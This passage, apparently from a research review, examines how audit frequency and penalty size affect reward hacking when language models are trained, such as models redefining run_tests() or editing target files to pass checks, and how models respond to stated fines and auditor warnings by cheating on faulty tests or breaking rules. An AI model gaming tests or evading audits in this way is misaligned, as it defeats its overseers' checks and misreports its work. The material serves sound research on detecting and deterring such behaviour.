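Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the size of a penalty instead of the chance of detection. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. In one run, they picked each problem's penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. In another, the penalty was always 3.6, the average of those five values.

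The two models behaved similarly, and the one with the constant penalty did slightly better. The model with varying penalties answered "I don't know" only 8 percentage points more often at the highest stated penalty than at the lowest. Separate models, each trained on a single penalty, differed by 34 points. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the variation acted partly as noise around the average during training.

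That is how a learner that follows the expected penalty should behave if it ignores the number in the prompt. But these penalties varied far less than rare fines do. Their standard deviation was about equal to their average. With a fixed fine, the standard deviation per violation is twice the average at a detection rate of 20% and seven times at 2%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) comes closer to the audit problem. The model had to replace six digits according to a rule, and a quick check covered only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass this check. Ordinary training raised the share of answers that passed to 99.4%, but only 2.2% were correct.

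Moya and colleagues then audited 100%, 50% or 25% of the answers that passed and divided each detected error by the audit rate, which keeps the expected correction constant. With their main method, the final share of correct answers was 97.2% with full auditing, 93.9% at the 50% rate and 95.2% at the 25% rate, so rarer audits worked nearly as well. Each run used only 320 answers from a model with half a billion parameters.

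However, Moya and colleagues also rescaled the total correction at each step to a length set by the optimiser's own update. This cancels the division by the audit rate, because a correction four times as large shrinks back to the same length. It also prevents the extreme updates that a rare, heavy fine can cause. Their result shows that a policy can learn from fewer audits when the trainer limits the size of each correction, but it doesn't compare certainty with severity at a constant expected penalty.

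Li and colleagues made the correction larger as audits became rarer. In a coding task, they audited 10% of the answers that passed a quick check, instead of 33%, and multiplied the audits' effect on the advantages by 3.1 to keep the average correction roughly the same. Cheating fell to 0.04% of answers by the end of training, and total cheating over the run didn't differ detectably from that with 33% audits. With 10% audits and no multiplication, cheating persisted in at least 40% of answers. The result with the larger correction comes from a single run, and the audits targeted particular groups of answers.

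Such a correction can reduce accuracy, as happened in an arithmetic task. Li and colleagues audited a random 28% of the passing answers and divided the correction by 0.28, without group normalisation. Cheating fell below 1% in all three runs, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with the targeted method they recommend. With a full audit, which gives cheating answers the same average reward as the random audits did, accuracy was within about two points of the targeted method's. As with the 2% fine, the policy trained with random audits learned to avoid violations but wrote worse answers than it could have, so noise is a more plausible explanation for Wang and colleagues' result than underweighting.

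## Audits of cheating in code and arithmetic training

In code and arithmetic, an answer either does the task or it doesn't, so researchers can count violations exactly. This was not possible in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where violations came in degrees and other models had to judge the answers. Li and colleagues trained one language model on each kind of task, varying how many answers they audited, which ones, and how heavily they penalised a hack. They did not keep the expected penalty constant, but it was similar enough across some runs to show the effect of each choice.

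### Two tasks and their hacks

In the coding task, the model writes programs for problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. *Steering RL Training* introduced this set-up, which has a loophole in its grader. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. If the model writes its own function with that name, the grader runs it instead of the real tests, but nobody tells the model this. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. Some of its functions printed results without checking them, and others did nothing. After 200 steps, it cheated on about 79% of test problems.

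*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the arithmetic task, in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can also edit the file that states the target and the file that tests the answer. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 29, an honest answer is 3 × 8 + 5. A cheating model can pass the test by writing 3 + 5 + 8 and changing the target to 16. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target in all its hacks.

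In both tasks, the quick check is whether the provided test passes. An audit runs the real LeetCode tests in the coding task, and compares the expression with the original numbers and target in the arithmetic task. Li and colleagues used the same two models and started from points in unaudited training where about a quarter of rollouts were already hacks. Each run then lasted 40 steps of 256 rollouts. They audited only rollouts that passed the quick check, usually 33% of them in coding and 28% in arithmetic. They measured late hacking as the share of all rollouts in the last ten steps that were hacks.

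The first coding step would contain about 60 hacks, and a random audit of a third of the passes would catch about 20 of them, so a complete lack of exposure to the penalty can't explain any failure of audits in these runs.

### A penalty that reverses the push

In the coding task, a program that passed earned 3.5 and a well-formed program that failed earned 0.5. Li and colleagues usually gave a caught hack −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. The corresponding rewards in the arithmetic task were 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8.

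Suppose a group of 16 contains four hacks and twelve failures. Without an audit, the mean reward is 1.25, so each hack has a centred advantage of +2.25 and each failure −0.75. If the trainer audits all four hacks, the mean falls to −0.25. Each hack then has an advantage of −2.25 and each failure +0.75. The audit reverses the update without changing its size. Normalisation doesn't alter this, because the rewards have the same spread as before.

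The trainer could instead give a caught hack 0.5, the same reward as an honest failure. All 16 rollouts would earn 0.5, so every advantage would be zero. This is like a law that makes thieves return what they stole but never fines them. When Li and colleagues audited every pass with this milder reward, late hacking was 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three runs. With a reward of −2.5 for a caught hack, it was zero in all three. Certain detection alone was therefore not always enough, and a caught hack had to earn less than an honest failure.

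Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties that still left a detected hack with more reward than a failure. An honest solution earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a detected hack earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They detected every hack. The penalties reduced hacking to below 20% of rollouts, from a peak of 80% to 90% without them, and larger penalties worked better.

A hack that earns 0.25 is below average in a group with enough honest solutions, so the update discourages it. In a group of only hacks and failures, it is above average, and normalisation would give it the same positive advantage as a hack with no penalty. A large enough penalty avoids this. *HackTrace* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a coding task and reduced each reward by ten times a monitor's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. Hacks made up 4.0% of passing answers, compared with 95.9% without the penalty.

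### Why random audits failed

Random audits had almost no effect on hacking in the coding task. When Li and colleagues audited a third of the passing programs, chosen one by one, the rate of hacking late in training was between 45.6% and 55.8% in three runs, compared with 53.4% in a run without audits. When they audited whole groups in random order, the rate was 36.3% to 51.7% in the coding task and 50.1% in a single arithmetic run.

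A hack earned 3.5 when it went undetected and −2.5 when the trainer caught it. At an audit rate of 33%, it earned 1.52 on average, three times as much as an honest failure. On problems the policy couldn't solve, a learner that weighed every outcome correctly would have cheated too, so the policy's cheating doesn't show that it ignored the penalty. With this penalty, the trainer has to catch more than half of all hacks before cheating earns less than failing.

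The policy also added fake test functions to correct programs. An audit penalised a program only if it failed the real tests, so a fake test carried no penalty when the program was correct. After training with random group audits, 84% to 95% of late rollouts defined their own tests, including nearly all the correct ones. On new problems, the policy defined its own tests in more than 90% of answers in both the easiest and the hardest third. But only 1.9% of answers in the easiest third were hacks, compared with 31.8% in the hardest, because more of the programs for easy problems were correct and didn't need the fake test to pass.

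This policy solved about as many coding problems as one that had stopped cheating. It hacked mainly on problems it would otherwise have failed, so accuracy on honest solutions would not have revealed the hacks.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

Li and colleagues propose a different way to choose the audits. They audit every passing rollout in the groups with the fewest passes, then move on to groups with more passes until the budget runs out. With the usual penalty and a 33% budget, these low-pass audits reduced hacking to near zero within about ten steps in all three coding runs. Late hacking was at most 0.16%.

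The low-pass audits also used about half as many checks as random audits, for example 1,385 instead of 2,451 in the first run. The number of checks is set as a share of the passes, so it falls once hacks no longer add passes.

Low-pass groups matter because training reinforces a hack most strongly when few other rollouts pass. In a group of K rollouts with k passes that are all hacks, each hack has a normalised advantage of

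√((K − 1)(K − k) ÷ (K × k))

The table applies this to groups of 16.

| Passes in the group, all hacks | Advantage of each hack without an audit | Advantage of each hack after a full audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | −3.75 |
| 4 | +1.68 | −1.68 |
| 8 | +0.97 | −0.97 |
| 12 | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| 15 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

An audit changes a hack's advantage by 7.5 if the hack is the only pass in its group, but by only about 1.1 if the group has 12 passes.

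Low-pass groups also contain a higher proportion of hacks, probably because few rollouts pass when a problem is too hard to solve honestly. In the first five coding steps, 55% to 63% of audits of low-pass groups found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of audits of random groups.

Both methods checked every pass in the groups they selected and started with the same budget, so the difference in hacking came from where the trainer placed the audits rather than how many it ran. In a single pair of arithmetic runs, auditing low-pass groups reduced late hacking to 0.1%, compared with 50.1% when auditing random groups.

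Even well-placed audits kept hacking rare only when a caught hack earned less than a failure. In single coding runs, Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. Late in training, the hacking rate was 0.04% when a caught hack earned −2.5, but 46.4% when it earned 0.5, the same as a failure. With the milder reward, auditing eight random groups did no worse, at 42.5%. Hacking had spread by then, and over 80% of hacks were in groups with at least 12 passes, which the low-pass audits rarely covered.

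### More audits or a heavier penalty

The coding runs in the next table all used low-pass audits, so certainty and severity can be compared with audit placement fixed. The third column multiplies the share of passes audited by the drop in reward for a caught hack. This approximates the expected penalty, though low-pass audits probably catch a larger share of hacks than of passes.

| Passes audited | Reward for a caught hack | Share audited × drop in reward | Late hacking | Runs |
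|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.5 | 0.6 | 40.2% and 45.0% | 2 |
| 10% | −11.5 | 1.5 | 7.9%, and rising | 1 |
| 20% | −2.5 | 1.2 | 0.1% and 0.3% | 2 |
| 33% | −0.25 | 1.2 | Below 2% | 1 |
| 33% | −2.5 | 2.0 | 0.2% or less | 3 |

The three middle rows have similar expected penalties. The rare, heavy penalty has the largest, but only it failed to suppress hacking. At a 33% budget, a penalty of −0.25 suppressed hacking just as −2.5 did. So certainty mattered more than severity here, although two of the three middle rows rest on a single run.

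Under the heavy penalty, hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, then climbed to 10.2% in steps 36 to 40, a reversal that the 7.9% figure obscures. When Li and colleagues continued the run with a fresh optimiser, hacking reached 44.9% within ten steps. Had the experiment stopped at step 20, the penalty would have seemed to work. The successful runs also lasted only 40 steps, and Li and colleagues did not test whether hacking would return in longer training.

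Group normalisation probably explains why the heavier penalty added so little. In a group of only hacks and failures where the trainer audits every pass, penalties of −0.25 and −11.5 give a caught hack the same advantage. The size of the penalty matters only in more varied groups. Suppose a group of 16 has four hacks, four correct programs and eight failures, and the trainer audits every pass. Each hack then has an advantage of −0.88 with a penalty of −0.25, −1.37 with −2.5, and −1.64 with −11.5, and no penalty could push it below −1.68.

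In one run with a 10% audit budget, Li and colleagues multiplied the audits' effect on the advantages by 3.1 after normalisation instead of before it. This removed nearly all hacking with 456 audits, a third as many as the standard method used with a 33% budget. Rare audits can therefore work if the extra severity reaches the policy. The result supports compression as the explanation, rather than a tendency to disregard rare penalties.

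The policy in the failed run at 10% with the ordinary penalty also had plenty of audits to learn from. It received 801, compared with roughly 850 in the corresponding run at 20%. The totals were close because the 20% rate removed hacking early, which reduced the number of later audits, while hacking continued at 10% and kept the number of passes, and therefore audits, high.

The timing of audits probably matters too. In one pilot, Li and colleagues began low-pass audits at step 120 of the unaudited run instead of step 80. Late hacking remained at 31.3% with a 20% budget and the ordinary penalty, although the same policy had eliminated it when audits began earlier. This was a single run, but it suggests that an audit rate high enough to stop hacking from spreading can be too low to reverse it later.

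### Runs in which a heavy penalty did help

Severity had a much larger effect in some runs with random audits. With an audit rate of 33% and a reward of −2.5 for caught hacks, hacking was about 50%. When Li and colleagues audited single passing programs at a rate of 40% and gave caught hacks −11.5, hacking fell below 2% in one run, and late hacking was 13.7% in the other. The audit rate was slightly higher, but the heavier penalty accounted for most of the change in incentive. The average reward for a hack fell from 1.52 to −2.5, well below the reward for an honest failure.

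The same penalty failed when the trainer audited whole groups at random, still at a 40% rate. In the two pairs of runs, late hacking was 39 and 32 points higher than with single audits. If every pass in a group is a hack, auditing the whole group can only reverse its normalised update, however heavy the penalty. Because 60% of such groups go unaudited, the average update still favours hacking.

Single audits spread the caught hacks over more groups. Each heavy penalty increases the variation in rewards within its group, which also reduces the advantage of the uncaught hacks there.

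The arithmetic runs separate severity from frequency more clearly. Each of the first four rows in the next table comes from one run with an audit rate of 28%. The reward of −5.94 is −0.8 corrected for the audit rate.

| Passes audited | Reward for a caught hack | Advantages | Late hacking | Audits used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | −0.8 | Normalised | 50.1% | 2,368 |
| Random single passes | −5.94 | Normalised | 19.1% | 1,832 |
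| Random single passes | −5.94 | Centred | 0.8% | 1,341 |
| Low-pass groups | −0.8 | Normalised | 0.1% | 1,403 |
| Every pass | −0.8 | Normalised | 0.1% | 5,089 |

The heavier penalty had its full effect only without normalisation. The first two rows do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because they also differ in whether the trainer audited groups or single passes. Still, random audits at 28% could remove nearly all hacking, so the audit rate alone did not cause the failure in the first row.

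### What random audits cost in accuracy

The policy in the third row learned to stop cheating, but all three policies trained that way solved fewer new problems than their low-pass counterparts. Li and colleagues also tried normalising first and correcting random groups afterwards.

In the coding task, hacking late in training was 0.1%, 3.4% and 0.2% in three runs with this correction, and accuracy did not detectably fall. This is weak evidence that the correction is harmless, because accuracy in this task hardly changed even when hacking was widespread. In the arithmetic task, hacking fell to between 0.35% and 2.2%, but the policies' success rate on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points lower than that of policies trained with low-pass audits.

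Some policies trained with random corrections wrote answers that ran past the length limit, but cutting these answers off doesn't explain the loss. When Li and colleagues let them continue to twice the limit, only 9 of 1,779 became correct in the single-audit runs and 7 of 1,863 in the group-audit runs.

The average update doesn't explain the loss in accuracy either, because full audits have the same average and caused no such loss. That leaves the random choice of which groups receive a large correction. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by making audits more likely in groups with fewer passes, while keeping the average correction and the budget the same. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points, recovering most of the 8.0-point loss in that run. However, they chose the audit probabilities using 5,250 earlier audits, which aren't included in the run's total of 1,498.

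Noise therefore seems to affect accuracy more than it affects hacking. The average push predicted hacking well. Li and colleagues calculated the total advantage of the hacks on about 1,000 prompts at the start of a run and predicted that hacking would disappear if the total was negative. The prediction was correct in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance.

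The size of the push was a less useful guide to late hacking. From step 120, another way of choosing audits produced a more negative total push than low-pass audits did, but late hacking was 47.8%, compared with 31.3% under low-pass audits. This method audited only some of the passes in a group, so which of several similar hacks received the penalty depended on chance.

### A correction that worked in one task and failed in another

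In the digit-replacement task of Moya and colleagues, auditing a quarter of the passing answers was enough to reduce hacking. Hacks fell from 39.1% of answers before reinforcement learning to 4.4%, averaged over five runs with only 72 audits each.

Their method leaves the reward from the quick check unchanged and adds a separate correction to each update:

1. Estimate from the audited answers which change in the weights would make hacks more likely.
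2. Remove the part of that change that would also alter the overall pass rate. This is the projection step.
3. Move the weights in the opposite direction.

If the pass rate stays the same and the quick check accepts every correct answer, any fall in hacks must come with an equal rise in correct answers. In practice, the projection made little difference to the final result. At 25% audits, the policy reached 96.1% correct without it and 95.2% with it. The projection mainly helped the policy improve sooner.

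Li and colleagues tried this method on the arithmetic task. The original version ruined the policy within one step, so they changed how it calculates the projection. With 28% of passes audited at random, the changed version had a late hacking rate of 64.8%, and 18.1% of its rollouts were correct, compared with 15.2% and 26.5% without the projection. Each result comes from one run.

The audit rates were almost the same in the two experiments, and both selected single passing answers at random, so neither the frequency nor the placement of audits can explain why the method worked in one and failed in the other. The models and training differed a good deal. Moya and colleagues adjusted a small set of added weights in a model with half a billion parameters, while Li and colleagues trained all 3 billion parameters of theirs. The change to the projection also means the original method's mathematical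 guarantees no longer apply.

Li and colleagues point out that the quick check continues to reward hacks at every step, while the projection stops the correction from directly opposing that reward. Hacking was less frequent without the projection, which fits this explanation. The difficulty of the task may also matter. Moya and colleagues had already trained their model on correct solutions to a simple replacement rule, so it could easily switch from a hack to a correct answer. A policy that can't solve many of its problems has fewer correct answers to switch to, and a correction that holds its pass rate constant can remove hacks only as fast as the policy learns to solve those problems.

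## Language models that meet rare penalties in their prompts

After training, a language model's weights stay fixed, but the model can still respond to new information in its prompt. The prompt can state the odds of a penalty or list past choices and their results, so researchers can offer a model the same gamble in both forms, as they do with people. They also know exactly which choices and results the model was given, because the whole history is text.

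### A hundred choices with a rare loss

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave repeated choices to 110 people and two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one problem, the safe option always paid zero, while the gamble won 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise lost 10, for an average loss of 0.1. Another problem reversed the signs, so the gamble usually lost 1 but had a 10% chance of winning 10. Nobody told the participants the odds, but they made 100 choices and saw the results of both options after each one.

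Some copies of the models made their choices in a running chat that kept the earlier rounds as messages. Others received a list of every past choice and result before each new choice.

| | Took the gamble with a rare loss | Took the gamble with a rare win | Chose whatever paid best in the previous round (rare-loss problem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini, running chat | 82% | 49% | 91% |
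| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, running chat | 85% | 14% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% | 81% |

Both models underweighted the rare loss more than people did. The raw gambling rates exaggerate the error somewhat, because the gamble averages only slightly less than zero. Many histories contain fewer losses than expected, so a player who always chose the option with the better average so far would still gamble a little under half the time. The models gambled far more often than that. They had also seen the loss, since the chance of 50 rounds without one is about 0.5%, and the full list showed the model every past loss again.

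GPT-4o mini's 49% probably isn't unbiased, although it is the only result that appears to be. In that condition, 92% of its choices fitted a rule of repeating a choice after a positive payoff and switching otherwise. The safe option never gave a positive payoff and the gamble usually lost, so a model following this rule switches almost every round and ends up near 50%.

After a rare loss, the models mostly avoided the gamble for one round and then returned to it as if the loss had not happened. People showed two patterns that the models did not. One was the wavy recency effect, in which they were most willing to gamble three rounds after a loss. The other was switching options after a surprise, even one that confirmed their last choice. For example, after playing safe, people moved to the gamble 58% of the time if it had just lost 10, compared with 48% if it had just won 1.

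In the running example, a learner who looks only at the previous round, and can see whether a violation would have led to a fine, violates 98% of the time at a 2% inspection rate and 80% of the time at a 20% rate. A person who recalls five violations violates 90% and 33% of the time at those inspection rates. Frequent fines would therefore deter this learner much less than they deter people, unless the authority caught more than half of all violations.

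Developers have long since replaced both models, and even slightly later tests found more variety. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn the payoffs of four decks of cards by drawing from them. Two of the decks are better than the others. They pay the same on average, but one brings small, frequent penalties and the other brings rarer penalties. All five models were better than people at avoiding the bad decks.

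In the last ten rounds, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the good deck with rare penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the good deck with frequent penalties. People chose the two decks about equally often. Both decks pay the same, so neither preference is a mistake, but a learner who underweights rare penalties would prefer the deck that has them. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

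### Described odds and listed outcomes

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found a similar division among 20 models. They used three pairs of options, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. The prompt either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 simulated payoffs from each option, and the model then chose once. Reading these lists is more like reading records, as Klingebiel and Zhu's participants did, than like choosing repeatedly, because the model never sees the result of its choice.

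Ge and colleagues compared each model with an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value. Across all the questions, the choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with this agent's at 0.86 or more. The correlation was below 0.5 for four conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For 360 people it was 0.14, probably because people tend to depart from expected value on these problems.

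Replacing the odds with a list moved all seven models away from expected value. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, more noticeable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and large for the conversational models. Smaller open reasoning models also changed a lot, so reasoning training alone doesn't remove the gap. People moved slightly towards expected value when they saw lists.

The gap doesn't show that the models underweighted rare events. Ge and colleagues fitted a probability-weighting curve to each model's choices. An exponent of 1 means correct weighting, and a higher one means that small probabilities are underweighted. When the models read lists, the exponents were 0.99 to 1.00 for the three leading reasoning models and 0.72 to 0.98 for the four conversational ones. At an exponent of 0.72, a 10% chance is overweighted as if it were about 16%. For the conversational models, the main change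 was in how reliably they picked the option with the higher value under the fitted curve. This reliability fell in seven of eight comparisons, so much of their gap looks like inconsistency.

These estimates are fragile. For GPT-5.1 with stated odds, the fitted exponent is 0.81, which lies outside the published 95% interval of 1.14 to 1.22. The choice problems are also poorly suited to detecting underweighting. Their rarest outcome has a probability of 10% and appears in a choice between a 10% chance of losing 7 and a 20% chance of losing 4. The expected losses are 0.7 and 0.8, so a model that underweights the rarer loss makes the same choice as one that weights it correctly. The version with gains has the same flaw.

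Sampling error may also explain part of the gap. An outcome with a 10% probability has a 12% chance of never appearing in a list of 20 random draws, and many models came closer to expected value with lists of 100. The best reasoning models can evidently work out a good choice from a list of outcomes, but this experiment can't show how they would treat a 2% chance of a heavy fine.

### Why prompts do not predict the effects of training

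Suppose a prompt lists 50 past violations that earned 0.4 each, one of which led to a fine of 50. A model that adds up the results finds a net loss of 30, which is a good reason to stop, while a model that reacts only to the latest line will probably continue. Both models infer their response from the text without any change to their weights, so the list has no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include it.

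During training, the fine changes the model's weights through the reward, so it doesn't have to appear in any text. If it doesn't appear, the model can't misread or forget it. The fine's effect then depends on how much the training method shrinks it and how noisy the updates are.

A model's response to penalties in its prompt may therefore differ from what it learns from penalties in training. A model that ignores a fine in its prompt could still learn to comply if the trainer uses centred advantages and enough audits. A reasoning model that calculates the loss of 30 correctly could learn to violate if the trainer audits 2% of rollouts and normalises the advantages. The amount of evidence also differs, as Horowitz and Plonsky's models each received about ten rare losses, while Wang and colleagues' training runs included thousands of audits.

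Training affects how a model responds to odds, though not necessarily through penalties. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the open Olmo 3 models saved at successive stages of training and found that the final reinforcement-learning stage had no systematic effect on the fitted curves. They suggest that the difference between reasoning and conversational versions arises earlier, when the models learn to imitate examples. A model's choices between gambles are therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning did to it.

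### Stating the fine

If audits are too rare for a model to learn much from them, a trainer or operator could tell the model about them. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested such statements on 12 models that acted as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental rule required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Some prompts mentioned no fine. Others described an audit as unlikely, with a $2,400 fine, as possible, with a $4,800 fine, or as likely, with a $7,200 fine.

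When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models complied every time. Adding the small, unlikely fine cut compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Five models still complied every time. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely.

These violations don't show underweighting. Using an uncertified supplier saved $2,400, the same amount as the small fine, so breaking the rule saved money on average unless the fine was certain. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to an experiment in which more parents arrived late after day-care centres began fining them for it. In both cases, the fine may have become a price for breaking the rule.

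News of an actual penalty had the opposite effect. With the small fine and a more neutrally worded rule, telling the model that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. If that company also paid $2,400, complying still didn't make financial sense, so the models seem to have taken the news as a sign that the rule was serious. News that another company had escaped an audit had a weaker effect and was significant for only two models.

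A model may also fail to work out what a stated audit policy implies. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and misleading reports of the factors behind an answer. Hiding factors was profitable under one audit policy, while the truthful report had the highest expected payoff under another. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of every report, the models nearly always followed the incentive. When it only described the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where that report had the highest expected payoff. Stating p and F may therefore have little effect on a model's choice unless the model multiplies them.

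### Warning that someone will check

A warning can mention a check without giving odds or a penalty. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass every test only by cheating, for example by adding a special case for the faulty test. In half of the episodes, the prompt said that a human auditor would review every change to the files.

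In the planned analysis of five models, the warning reduced the odds of cheating by an estimated 40% on average, but this reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect also differed widely between models, including two that Ozer and Nti added later.

| Model | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
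| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |

A clearer rule worked better than the warning. When the prompt said that the written instructions took priority and that the model could leave the faulty test failing, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes. But this rule removed the reason to cheat, so the result doesn't show how to deter a model that still gains from cheating.

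In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 103 of its 120 coding episodes, which is a reason to doubt that hypothetical choices predict behaviour. A model that chooses sensibly between two described gambles might still take a similar risk during a task.

In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on seven open models that had to fill in records such as tax reports. Saying that someone might check the record reduced false reporting in seven of 35 combinations of model and scenario, increased it in five and made no difference in 23. But only 3.5% of records in this part of the study were false when the prompt didn't mention an evaluation, so warnings could not lower the rate by much. In a version where the models used software tools, telling them that they were being evaluated lowered the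 rate from 32.4% to 25.4%. Most of the decreases were inconsistent across repeated runs.

Differences between models can be much larger than these effects. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave the same kind of coding task to 44 model versions, without the auditor's warning. Model version explained 44% of the variation in cheating, compared with 5% for the task and the pressure in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of episodes and Claude Opus 5, released a month later, in 2%. The study can't show which changes in training or design caused the drop, or how much of newer models' better behaviour is due to their recognising a test.

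Actual penalties in the prompt don't always deter either. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), language models played the members of a simulated society and could read the sanctions they received. One of them, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its profile told it to create conflict, which the sanctions punished. Its penalties were frequent, so its profile explains its offending better than underweighting of rare penalties does.

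### The comparison that is missing

No study of language models appears to have varied the stated probability and size of a penalty separately. Okamoto and colleagues raised both together. *Law in Silico* (2025) varied only severity, and found that harsher stated punishments lowered crime rates when a model simulated the citizens of several countries. The auditor's warning gave neither a probability nor a penalty.

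There is also little evidence on whether stating a penalty helps during training. Mohamadi and colleagues' model hardly responded to the penalties stated in its prompts. But those penalties applied to every wrong answer, so the experiment didn't test a rare audit.

A direct test could use the two regimes from the running example. Some prompts would give a 2% chance of a fine of 50 or a 20% chance of a fine of 5. Others would list 100 past violations that earned 0.4 each, with either two fines of 50 or twenty fines of 5. Both lists have a net loss of 60. A model that complied in every condition except after the list with two fines would be underweighting a penalty it had seen at its true rate. Moving those two fines to the end of the list would show whether the model was reacting mainly to the latest results.
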